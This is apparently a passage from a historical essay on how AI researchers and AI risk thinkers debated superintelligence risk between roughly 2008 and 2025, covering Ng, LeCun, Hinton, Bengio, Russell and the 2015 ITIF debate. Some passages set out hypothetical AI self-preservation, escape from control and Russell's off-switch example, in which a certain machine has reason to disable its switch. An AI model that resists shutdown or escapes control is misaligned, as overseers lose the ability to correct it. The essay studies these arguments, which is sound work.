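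On LessWrong, a member called OphilaDros posted the interview under a title saying that Ng "disses" concerns about unfriendly AI. Another member, IlyaShpitser, called this "Tribal talk", and OphilaDros changed the title to *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. The replies in the thread attack different parts of the comparison:

- One commenter accepted Ng's claim that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, and thought it was accurate "even after looking into the issue". The commenter's complaint was that Ng had not asked whether unproductive work might still be worthwhile, and had picked an example where it obviously was not.
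- Another explained that MIRI was not confident that AGI would come soon. Its position was that uncertainty about the date meant nobody should count on having enough time. This is an attack on the claim that the problem is centuries away.
- A third wrote that AIs "don't turn evil", and that if they could, Friendly AI would be half solved. Presumably the thought was that a machine able to turn from good to evil must have had good goals to begin with. The commenter expected AIs to depart from their intended programming instead, and thought this was no further away than a self-driving car hitting a group of people to avoid a dog. The reply therefore attacks both Ng's picture of the danger and his claim that it is centuries away.
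- A defender of Ng compared AI with fire, which burned some people without anyone concluding that nobody should use it until it was proved "friendly". The answer was that fire does not improve itself, which disputes the assumption that there will be time to react.

One commenter divided the dispute into three questions: whether a very intelligent machine could have bad goals, whether AGI was near, and whether the films were right. Ng had answered no to the last two, and the commenter could not tell what he thought about the first. But the commenter also noted that none of the three addressed Ng's actual objection, "that he doesn't see a fruitful open problem".

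Stuart Russell gave the best-known answer in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that the time to start on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. This shows that a distant problem may still need work now. The argument is weaker against Ng's own dates, because a problem due in 2315 that needs 40 years of work can wait until 2275. The asteroid is also an unusually well-defined problem. Engineers could measure its mass and speed and calculate how hard to push it, whereas Ng complained that nobody could describe the AI problem well enough to begin.

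In his other reply, Russell revised Ng's Mars comparison. He thought it gained force from the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. A fairer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for "what we might breathe, drink, or eat once we arrive". This reply is the more damaging one because it replaces crowding, which colonists can deal with after they have settled in, with a lack of air, which they would face on the first day. Russell was attacking the assumption that there will be time to respond after the machines exist, and his argument did not depend on when they would arrive.

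Neither reply shows what practical work a researcher should have started in 2015, and on that point Ng's case was respectable. It had weaknesses, since Michael Littman was already working on how people could tell machines what they care about, and the AAAI panel that Ng sat on had recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Ng's remark about committees suggests that he would not have stopped anyone from trying. He was explaining how he spent his own time, but his comparison made other people's choice look foolish.

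### Other researchers in the press

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who ran AI research at Facebook, was more willing than Ng to treat the subject as worth discussing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that there would be important issues when it was. LeCun said people should talk about these issues but not yet act. One reason he gave was that the public overestimated the risk.

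LeCun often argued that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell quoted this and answered with Omohundro's argument about AI drives. LeCun was right that evolution gave animals their fears and that nobody has to copy them into a machine, but his point doesn't cover self-protection that a machine adopts as a means to another goal.

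At a conference at the Royal Society in London in 2015, Bostrom complained from the stage that people thought controlling AI was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both groups concluded there was nothing to do. Khatchadourian watched him talk afterwards with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he belonged to "the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

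Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton replied that there was no good record of "less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", except for babies controlling their mothers, which biology helps them do. He seemed about to say more when another scientist called everyone to drinks.

Hinton shared the AI risk thinkers' doubts about whether AI could be controlled, but he rejected short timelines and feared governments at least as much as machines. A reporter could have made him look like a sceptic by accurately quoting only his date, or like an alarmist by accurately quoting only his answer about control. A short quotation can reliably show that a speaker held one opinion and was willing to state it in public, but it seldom shows what other opinions the speaker would have added.

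Others whom Khatchadourian interviewed were less certain than their public positions suggested. Oren Etzioni, who had once given a short reply to a talk by Bostrom before an audience, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". But he told Khatchadourian that he would not rule out being wrong and that much of the disagreement was about time scales. Tom Mitchell, who had left the AAAI panel's meeting in 2009 wanting to speak out about privacy, said he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. But Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early.

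John Markoff, whose story had made the AAAI panel famous, returned to the subject in May 2015. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) compared the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates with what rescue robots could actually do. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about to hold the final of a contest in which robots would have an hour to complete eight tasks that a person could probably do in less than ten minutes. At the previous contest, the robots were so slow at opening doors and climbing ladders that reporters compared the event to watching paint dry. People guided the robots by radio and still had to help them into the driver's seat of a vehicle. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years, but planning and other kinds of thinking had made little.

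This is good evidence that nobody was about to build a Terminator. But it has little bearing on the danger Bostrom imagined, a machine that works through computers and persuades or pays people to do the physical work. Markoff described the worry as being about "self-aware machines out to do harm", although none of the remarks he quoted from Musk, Hawking or Gates mentions self-awareness. His article also includes a warning against judging by one year's robots. In DARPA's first race for driverless cars, in 2004, no vehicle got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course, but the next year Sebastian Thrun's team won the prize.

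### Headlines and Terminators

The online headline of Markoff's article mentioned the Terminator, but the printed newspaper used a calmer one, "A Reality Check for A.I." Khatchadourian wrote that because people argued about AI risk mainly on blogs and in the popular press, the two sides "have appeared in caricature", with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it. His own article credited the Mars remark only to "another leading researcher", so his readers could not look up the rest of what Ng had said.

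In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. A writer for Popular Science interviewed the institute and one of the researchers who had contributed to the letter, and concluded that reporters were misreading it on purpose. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (Malachiorion, 2015), he summarised his article by asking who would protect mankind from its "willfully ignorant journalists".

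Coverage like this gave each side a poor idea of the other. A researcher who read that famous men feared evil robots could answer that software does not turn evil, and would not have learned from the story that a different argument existed. The AI risk thinkers read that answer in another story and concluded that the researcher had not understood them. A LessWrong member in the thread about Ng worried mostly about publicity. The member thought Ng had said nothing that would advance the discussion, but might push the subject back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

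Reporters did not invent all the talk of evil machines. Musk himself had said that AI would "summon the demon", so anyone who replied that software could not be evil was responding to what he had said. Bad coverage also does not explain why John Searle, who had read Bostrom's book, still argued against the version of AI risk shown in films.

### Earlier meetings before an audience

Some of the AI risk thinkers and AI researchers who seemed to be talking past each other in 2014 and 2015 had already met. The Singularity Institute invited AI researchers to its conference, the Singularity Summit, where Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks both spoke in 2007. Brooks therefore knew of the AI risk thinkers seven years before he published his essay telling everybody to relax. But speakers can give separate talks without responding to each other, so a shared programme is stronger evidence that they had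 contact than that they debated.

In the autumn of 2008, the video site Bloggingheads hosted a conversation of almost an hour and a half between Yudkowsky and Jaron Lanier. According to *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), they discussed whether people are machines, Lanier attacked modern IQ tests, and Yudkowsky defended what Lanier regarded as the "ideology" of AI research. Six years later, Lanier called AI a myth. He had already heard the case for worry from its chief advocate, but he thought the whole way of talking about machines was mistaken.

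In August 2009 Yudkowsky talked on the same site with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. They discussed the singularity and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Aaronson thought human-level AI was extremely remote, and one viewer was astonished that he had put it more than 1,000 years away. He also doubted that a handful of people in a basement could solve Friendly AI, because science does not usually progress that way. He was therefore objecting to the institute's plan as well as its forecast. His objection to the plan was more useful than most because it applies even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger.

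The comments on Aaronson's blog show how Yudkowsky, an outsider, looked to the scientists and programmers who read it. One reader called him pushy and condescending and said it was pointless to debate a singularity that would either arrive or not. Aaronson replied in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had been happy to debate the questions because he thought they were important. He did not himself believe that the singularity was near and that people could still influence how it turned out, but he wrote that it would be sensible for someone who really believed this to be "really, really obsessed" with it.

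He admitted that Yudkowsky's manner had sometimes bothered him too. But he balked at dismissing what someone said because they came across as a know-it-all child, partly because people had often treated him that way. He suggested that the reader imagine explaining evolution to a creationist. Anyone who does this sounds exasperated, and Yudkowsky thought his own conclusions were about as well established as evolution. The reader apologised for his harsh comment and named evidence that would change his mind. If within ten years a car could drive him downtown in rush hour and park itself, he would think the singularity might be closer than it looked.

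Another reader recalled that Bloggingheads had recently outraged its other contributors by inviting creationists, and wondered why nobody had objected to the singularity. Aaronson took a small risk with his reputation by appearing with Yudkowsky in 2009, which makes his patience more notable. He apologised to viewers in case he and Yudkowsky had "agreed too much". Volunteers later transcribed the conversation, and MIRI announced the transcript in *New Transcript* (2013), so the institute evidently thought a sceptic's objections were worth preserving.

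LeCun, Hinton, Schmidhuber and Ng also spoke to the public without a reporter, in question sessions on the discussion site Reddit in 2014 or 2015. A LessWrong member who had read Schmidhuber's session reported that Schmidhuber believed in the singularity and expected AIs to be indifferent to people, if not hostile. Schmidhuber had told Alexander Kruel something similar by email in 2011, and the fact that he gave this view to different questioners four years apart makes it more likely that he had thought it through. Gates wrote in his own Reddit session that he did not understand why some people were not concerned, and Markoff quoted the sentence near the top of his article about rescue robots.

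### The Washington debate of June 2015

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF mentioned that year's "parade of digital supervillains" in films and asked whether the sky was really falling. Russell and Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, argued that the danger should be taken seriously. The other speakers were the roboticists Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson.

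The two groups already overlapped. Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* that Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute and that he and Veloso had each received one of its research grants.

Atkinson, a policy expert rather than an AI researcher, was the fiercest critic. He wanted the government to double or triple AI research, which he expected to cure diseases and relieve poverty. He told the other speakers that their earlier statements suggested to policymakers and the media "that we could all die", as InsideSources reported, and he accused some of them of Luddism. He worried that frightened politicians might cut the field's funding. Atkinson went further than McAllester's subgroup, which had wanted to reassure the public in 2009, by asking worried scientists to say less about their concerns.

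Soares answered that even a 5% risk of human extinction from AI would be "a huge frickin' deal". The figure was hypothetical, but the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a higher probability of an existential catastrophe, 8% on average. He agreed with Atkinson about the coverage, saying that it was hard for him to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

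Atkinson and Russell had the most direct exchange about the danger itself. Atkinson thought the risk was limited because nobody could yet design a robot with intentions of its own. Russell replied, much as he had on Edge, that a system without intentions could be dangerous if it planned better than people and had different goals. According to IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015), he compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that switching off a superintelligent system would not help because it would have planned for that. He did not want people to keep driving towards a cliff and hope to "run out of gas" before they reached it.

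Veloso compared AI to ordinary technology. She argued that a map program might direct someone into an alley where a gunman was waiting, but people still use maps, and they come to trust a device by using it. Even a hair dryer, she noted, can be dangerous. Her own robots escorted visitors to her office and searched the web for information they lacked. She also doubted that anyone would soon combine language, planning and other abilities in one machine. Her argument is sound for products that fail one at a time, because the maker can fix the next one. Russell worried about a system that would prevent people from correcting it, and using ordinary devices gives people no experience with such a system.

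Everyone made some concessions. Soares expected AI to bring "lots and lots of benefits" and said that the call to action was not to stop. He objected that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went into making machines more capable and very little into making them share people's goals. Russell wanted the government to keep funding basic research. Atkinson supported money for safety measures and accepted that people should turn back if a risk was too high, whatever the benefits. Veloso wanted more research funding to build protections into future AI. Atkinson and Soares still disagreed mainly about whether talking about extinction in public did more harm or good. That depends on how politicians and newspapers respond, and neither man offered evidence on it.

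Arkin criticised his own profession, saying "We are an arrogant crew, and we think we know what's best", and told the audience not to leave the matter to AI researchers or roboticists. No mainstream researcher had criticised the field so bluntly in the AAAI report or in the replies to Bostrom's book.

Other accounts of the same morning gave a different impression of Arkin. Medill (2015), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, left out the remark about an arrogant crew and reported that he thought it was premature to worry about human safety. Its story began by suggesting that films such as *Ex Machina* might not be too far off. CIO, a business technology site, published a very similar report under a headline about scientists who "downplay the risks", and counted Arkin among those with a less alarmist view.

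The organisers' summary also changed the meaning of a forecast by Soares. He had said, "if I was going to be bold", that superhuman machines would arrive in somewhere between five and 150 years, which was his way of saying that he did not know. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) presents the same range as a disagreement among the speakers rather than one speaker's uncertainty.

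Arkin's two statements are compatible, since a person can think that superintelligence is too remote to fear and also that researchers shouldn't decide this alone. After the debate, he told a reporter that scientists applying to the National Science Foundation for AI research funding should include an explanation of the research's social implications, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat? Experts weigh the risks*. No ethics panel would review these explanations, but Arkin hoped that writing them would help the scientists "come to grips with their own trajectories".

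## What participants said in later years

Several people in these exchanges later explained why they had taken part or stayed away. The best-known explanations came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI risk had become a public issue and some of the speakers had changed sides. People looking back after such a change may misremember how many doubts they had or how good their reasons were. One book provides a partial check on these accounts, because its interviews took place after the debates of 2014 and 2015 but before the most famous changes of mind.

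For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 people, most of them prominent AI researchers, between February and August of that year. He raised the risks of AI with all of them, whatever their views, whereas most later interviewers sought out people who had changed their minds. Each person could revise and expand the edited transcript, so the answers are more considered than press quotations.

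### The sceptics in 2018

Ford asked Andrew Ng whether a superintelligent system might escape human control. Ng repeated his comparison with overpopulation on Mars and again spoke of "evil killer robots", although the question had not mentioned them. When Ford asked about a fast takeoff, Ng said the idea came from "very naive and very simplistic extrapolations". He did not expect superintelligence to appear suddenly, just as he did not expect Mars to become overpopulated overnight. He now said explicitly that people would have time to react, which his comparison had only implied in 2015, but he gave little reason for believing it.

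Yann LeCun began with "the Terminator scenario" and said the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence. Ford pointed out that Bostrom's argument needs no such desire, only a goal that the machine pursues in a harmful way. LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build AGI would tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. He expected engineers to train a machine's values, much as parents teach children right from wrong. Pei Wang had made the same comparison in 2012, but thought nobody could guarantee how the child would turn out.

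LeCun also argued that every physical process eventually runs short of something, and that people who expect a fast takeoff ignore this friction. A simple equation for growth with a ceiling is d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*K*), where *I* is intelligence, *r* the rate of growth and *K* the ceiling. If *K* is 1,000 times the human level, friction slows growth by only 0.1% when the machine matches a person. The argument is reassuring only if the ceiling is low or growth is slow to begin with, and LeCun didn't show either.

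He said he had talked to Elon Musk several times, and that "none of us have been able to convince him" that Bostrom's hard takeoff would not happen. He clearly knew Bostrom's argument before Ford raised it, so bad press coverage can't explain why he started with the Terminator. His reason for not working on the problem was that designing safe AI would be much easier than designing AI, as brakes are easier to invent than an engine, and someone who believes that can reasonably leave safety until later.

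Rodney Brooks guessed that AGI would arrive in 2200, and said that no machine was yet anywhere near as good as an insect. He compared the fear of AGI to eighteenth-century Parisians' fear that hot-air balloons would suck out people's souls. He also called predicting the future of AI "just a power game for isolated academics". This explained academics' warnings much as Yudkowsky had explained their dismissals, as the result of a concern for status.

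Oren Etzioni sounded more accommodating than he had in 2016. He told Ford that he was not dismissing the existential threat and that it was "great for a small number of philosophers and mathematicians" to think about it, but he did not think anyone could do much about it yet. He called alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want, "just a technical problem" about reinforcement learning and objectives. If so, AI researchers were better placed to solve it than philosophers.

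### Russell's explanation

By then Stuart Russell had an answer to Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to work on. He told Ford that the field had defined AI slightly wrongly, as machines that achieve their own objectives. He wanted machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and he said this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

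Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it first lets an owner who knows the plan's value decide whether to switch it off, the owner stops the bad plan and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing from leaving the owner in control, and if it thinks the owner might press the switch by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. Russell acknowledged that results like this hold in a simplified mathematical setting. Even so, AI researchers could work on this problem with familiar tools.

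Russell had collected between 25 and 30 arguments from colleagues who dismissed the danger, and he said that none made sense. He suspected that these colleagues were reacting defensively, feeling threatened by the idea and looking for a reason to put it aside. He also found it ironic that people in AI had spent 60 years refuting philosophers who said AI would fail, and were now saying so themselves. He called this only "one of my theories", and it does not fit everyone, since LeCun and Brooks both expected AI to succeed eventually.

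Russell also described how he came to write publicly about the danger in 2014. National Public Radio had asked to interview him about the film *Transcendence*, so he saw it during a stopover in Boston. Early in the film, someone shoots an AI professor from Berkeley, where Russell taught. He then wrote an article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists that was "at least superficially" a review of the film. *Transcendence* thus prompted one of the field's best-known members to make a serious argument about AI's danger, although many researchers complained that films had confused the public about AI.

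### Why Bengio set the arguments aside

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, took no prominent part in the exchanges before 2016. He later gave the fullest explanation of why a leading researcher might stay out of them. When Ford asked him in 2018 about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Bengio said he was not concerned but thought it fine that some people studied the question. He called such scenarios science fiction, "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and worried that they distracted people from autonomous weapons, political manipulation and biased data.

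Yoshua Bengio later changed his mind about AI risk. In August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He had expected it to differ so much from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it, and had assumed that society would enjoy large benefits first. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he replies "I used to think exactly like this" to an imagined sceptic who asks whether anyone could have worked out rules for aeroplane safety before the Wright brothers.

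These memories fit what Bengio told Ford, so hindsight does not seem to have distorted his account of his reasons much. But he wrote in 2023, though he had not said so in 2018, that he had been "somehow looking the other way", because people want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think it might be destructive. He told TIME, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". In another TIME interview, he said people hold inconsistent beliefs partly to avoid losing face and to fit into groups.

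This part of his account is harder to check. A person who has changed his mind may prefer to blame a bias for his old opinion, even if it was reasonable on the evidence he had. However, there is some support for the account from before 2023. In 2015, when he had no change of mind to explain, Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

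Bengio's account is also evidence on whether more outreach would have made a difference. In the autumn of 2023 he told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that he had first come across the idea of AI risk about ten years earlier. He said "it was not a subject" in machine learning. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very worried about it, but Bengio "didn't really pay too much attention". If someone had asked him then whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have replied that researchers would simply build them to do what people want.

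In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He followed the argument about machines with the wrong objectives, but still felt good about his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from between 20 and 100 years to between five and 20. At that point, he told Lovely, "one plus one equals two". He already believed from Russell's book that safe AI was hard to build, and now he thought there might be little time left to learn how.

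Bengio heard the warning from a student in his own group and then from Russell, one of the field's most respected authors, but neither led him to change course. An email from the Singularity Institute probably would not have either. Bengio could still draw on Russell's argument once his estimate for human-level AI changed. Shane Legg and Bart Selman had likewise linked researchers' concern to how achievable human-level AI seemed.

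AI researchers' standards of evidence were another obstacle. Bengio told Ford that computer vision specialists would believe in deep learning only if it did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Hinton's students achieved that in 2012, and within a couple of years the specialists had switched methods. In his 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they draw conclusions, whereas judging catastrophic risk takes reasoning more like that of the social sciences. Because a convincing demonstration of their worst fear would have been a disaster, the AI risk thinkers had no result comparable to the one on ImageNet.

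The deep learning pioneers had themselves been a small group that most of the field ignored. Hinton recalled that, in a "fairly hostile environment", a Canadian institute spent about half a million dollars a year letting him, Bengio and LeCun meet and share unpublished ideas. The two main AI risk organisations had more than three times as much money in 2014. The deep learning group still won over the field, but its members could measure their success on tests that their critics already trusted.

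Bengio's estimate of how many researchers cared is much less reliable. He laughed as he told Lovely that about 0.1% of people in machine learning used to pay attention to existential risk and that perhaps 5% did by 2023. Some researchers may have worried in private, though nobody knows how many. *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, a University Affairs article about Bengio, quotes a remark that many people had been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". One researcher who declined to answer Alexander Kruel's questions had also been more willing to talk in private.

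Bengio's role changed along with his opinion. Britain appointed him to lead an international report on the risks of advanced AI, a public job that depended on people taking those risks seriously. He may play down disagreements because of that job. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, he thinks people exaggerate the split among scientists, and he and LeCun differ about the timing. In 2018, however, LeCun had also disputed how hard it would be to give a machine good values and whether a fast takeoff was possible.

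### What changed for Hinton

Hinton had held some of the relevant beliefs for years before his change of view, which is often described as a sudden conversion. In 2015 he doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. But in 2018 he told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He expected a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years.

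In the same interview he explained that people cannot give each other the strengths of the connections in their brains, so they have to teach by example, which is slow. He also predicted that very advanced AI would consist of many systems that learned from different data and shared the results. He did not describe either point as a danger.

By May 2023 Hinton was arguing that AI might overtake people because digital systems can pass on what they learn far faster than brains can, according to Bengio's summary of a Hinton talk. Bengio put the rate of speech at about 39 bits a second. At that rate, transmitting a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years, whereas computers can copy them directly. Hinton concluded that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would soon become superhuman.

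Bengio seems to have changed his mind mostly about how close such machines were. In early 2023 he thought the best systems were already more or less passing the Turing test, five years before the earliest date Hinton had given in 2018. Hinton left Google that spring to speak about the dangers, a few weeks after Bengio had spoken out. Bengio told TIME that they had reached the same conclusion. Hinton had been his mentor and they had worked together for decades, so their judgements were not independent.

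### What the AI risk thinkers said

Bostrom, whom Ford also interviewed in 2018, recalled how few people had thought about what would happen if AI succeeded. He said that while he was writing *Superintelligence*, it was hard to have a serious conversation about the subject because people "would dismiss it as just science fiction". He thought this had changed, but Bengio called the idea science fiction in Ford's book, so Bostrom may have based his view on the researchers who came to him.

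Bostrom credited the publicity with some of the change. He was not sure that as many talented people would have entered the field if nobody had first made the problem widely known, and he thought the response to Musk's warnings had been positive so far. By 2018 his institute was holding joint research seminars with DeepMind, and researchers could publish technical papers on alignment. Bostrom had written the most prominent book on the subject, so he had an interest in believing that attention helped. Bengio, Brooks and LeCun all rejected Musk's fears when Ford asked about them. Their answers suggest that although the publicity may have attracted students, it may also have given established researchers claims they could easily dismiss.

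Bostrom no longer wanted "further alarm or further hand-wringing". He preferred to work with companies and universities, and thought it was too early to ask governments to act on superintelligence because nobody knew what they should do. Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had taken a similar position in 2015, though Bostrom thought the danger was much greater.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for the public in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes 11 people from the field who think the danger is serious. One of the quotes is the estimate Legg sent to Kruel in 2011. The page also names people who signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, including Horvitz and David McAllester, two leaders of the sceptical AAAI panel.

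In 2009 Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson that he felt little need to explain the opinions of experts who had not read his arguments. The book's website now cites expert opinion and tells readers to treat the estimates as experts "reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". Yudkowsky could give more weight to Bengio without contradicting himself, because Bengio had studied the arguments. But the page also cites a 2022 survey of researchers from two machine learning conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It doesn't say whether they had read any of the arguments. Hanson could have asked why a survey like that should count only when it supports Yudkowsky.

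The page is also a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. It quotes no sceptics, and several of the people it quotes, including Legg, Russell, Paul Christiano and Victoria Krakovna, were already concerned before 2016. Even researchers who now agree about the danger can misstate Yudkowsky's view. Hinton, for example, said that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster. A note on the page corrects this and calls it "an insane degree of confidence".

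### Outside studies of the community

Scholars who took no part in the early exchanges have since studied the AI risk thinkers and their successors as a community. The main study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who asked how people who shared a concern about AI built and maintained a common way of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, had merged into one community whose social life and research reinforced each other.

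*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper that proposes rules for the field, draws on their findings. It describes a close-knit network that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and warns that the network's members could come to think too much alike. Some of the earlier record fits this description, including the jargon in Kruel's question about AIXI.

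But Ahmed and her co-authors were mainly interested in the community's recent influence, and much of what they describe came later, including the large grants that a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made in 2022. They also chose not to study other groups in depth, so their findings cannot show whether AI risk thinkers were more closed than other researchers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had also relied on small meetings and mutual trust while most of their field ignored them.

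The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. As Hendrix (2024) reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes Ahmed as treating familiar stories about AI as political artefacts. That approach suits a study of how an idea gains influence, but it doesn't show whether the idea is true.

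Other critics go further. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, calls the community "insular" and notes that it developed mainly outside universities. Following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, it traces the community's ideas partly to eugenics. An idea's origins are weak evidence about why a particular computer scientist ignored it in 2010, and none of the researchers in these interviews gave eugenics as a reason.

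Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the more practical criticism that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. Bengio's recollection complicates this, since a young researcher who wanted to discuss the risk in 2013 would have found that people in machine learning did not treat it as a subject. Even Krueger, who was already in a leading academic group, could not get his supervisor to give it much attention.
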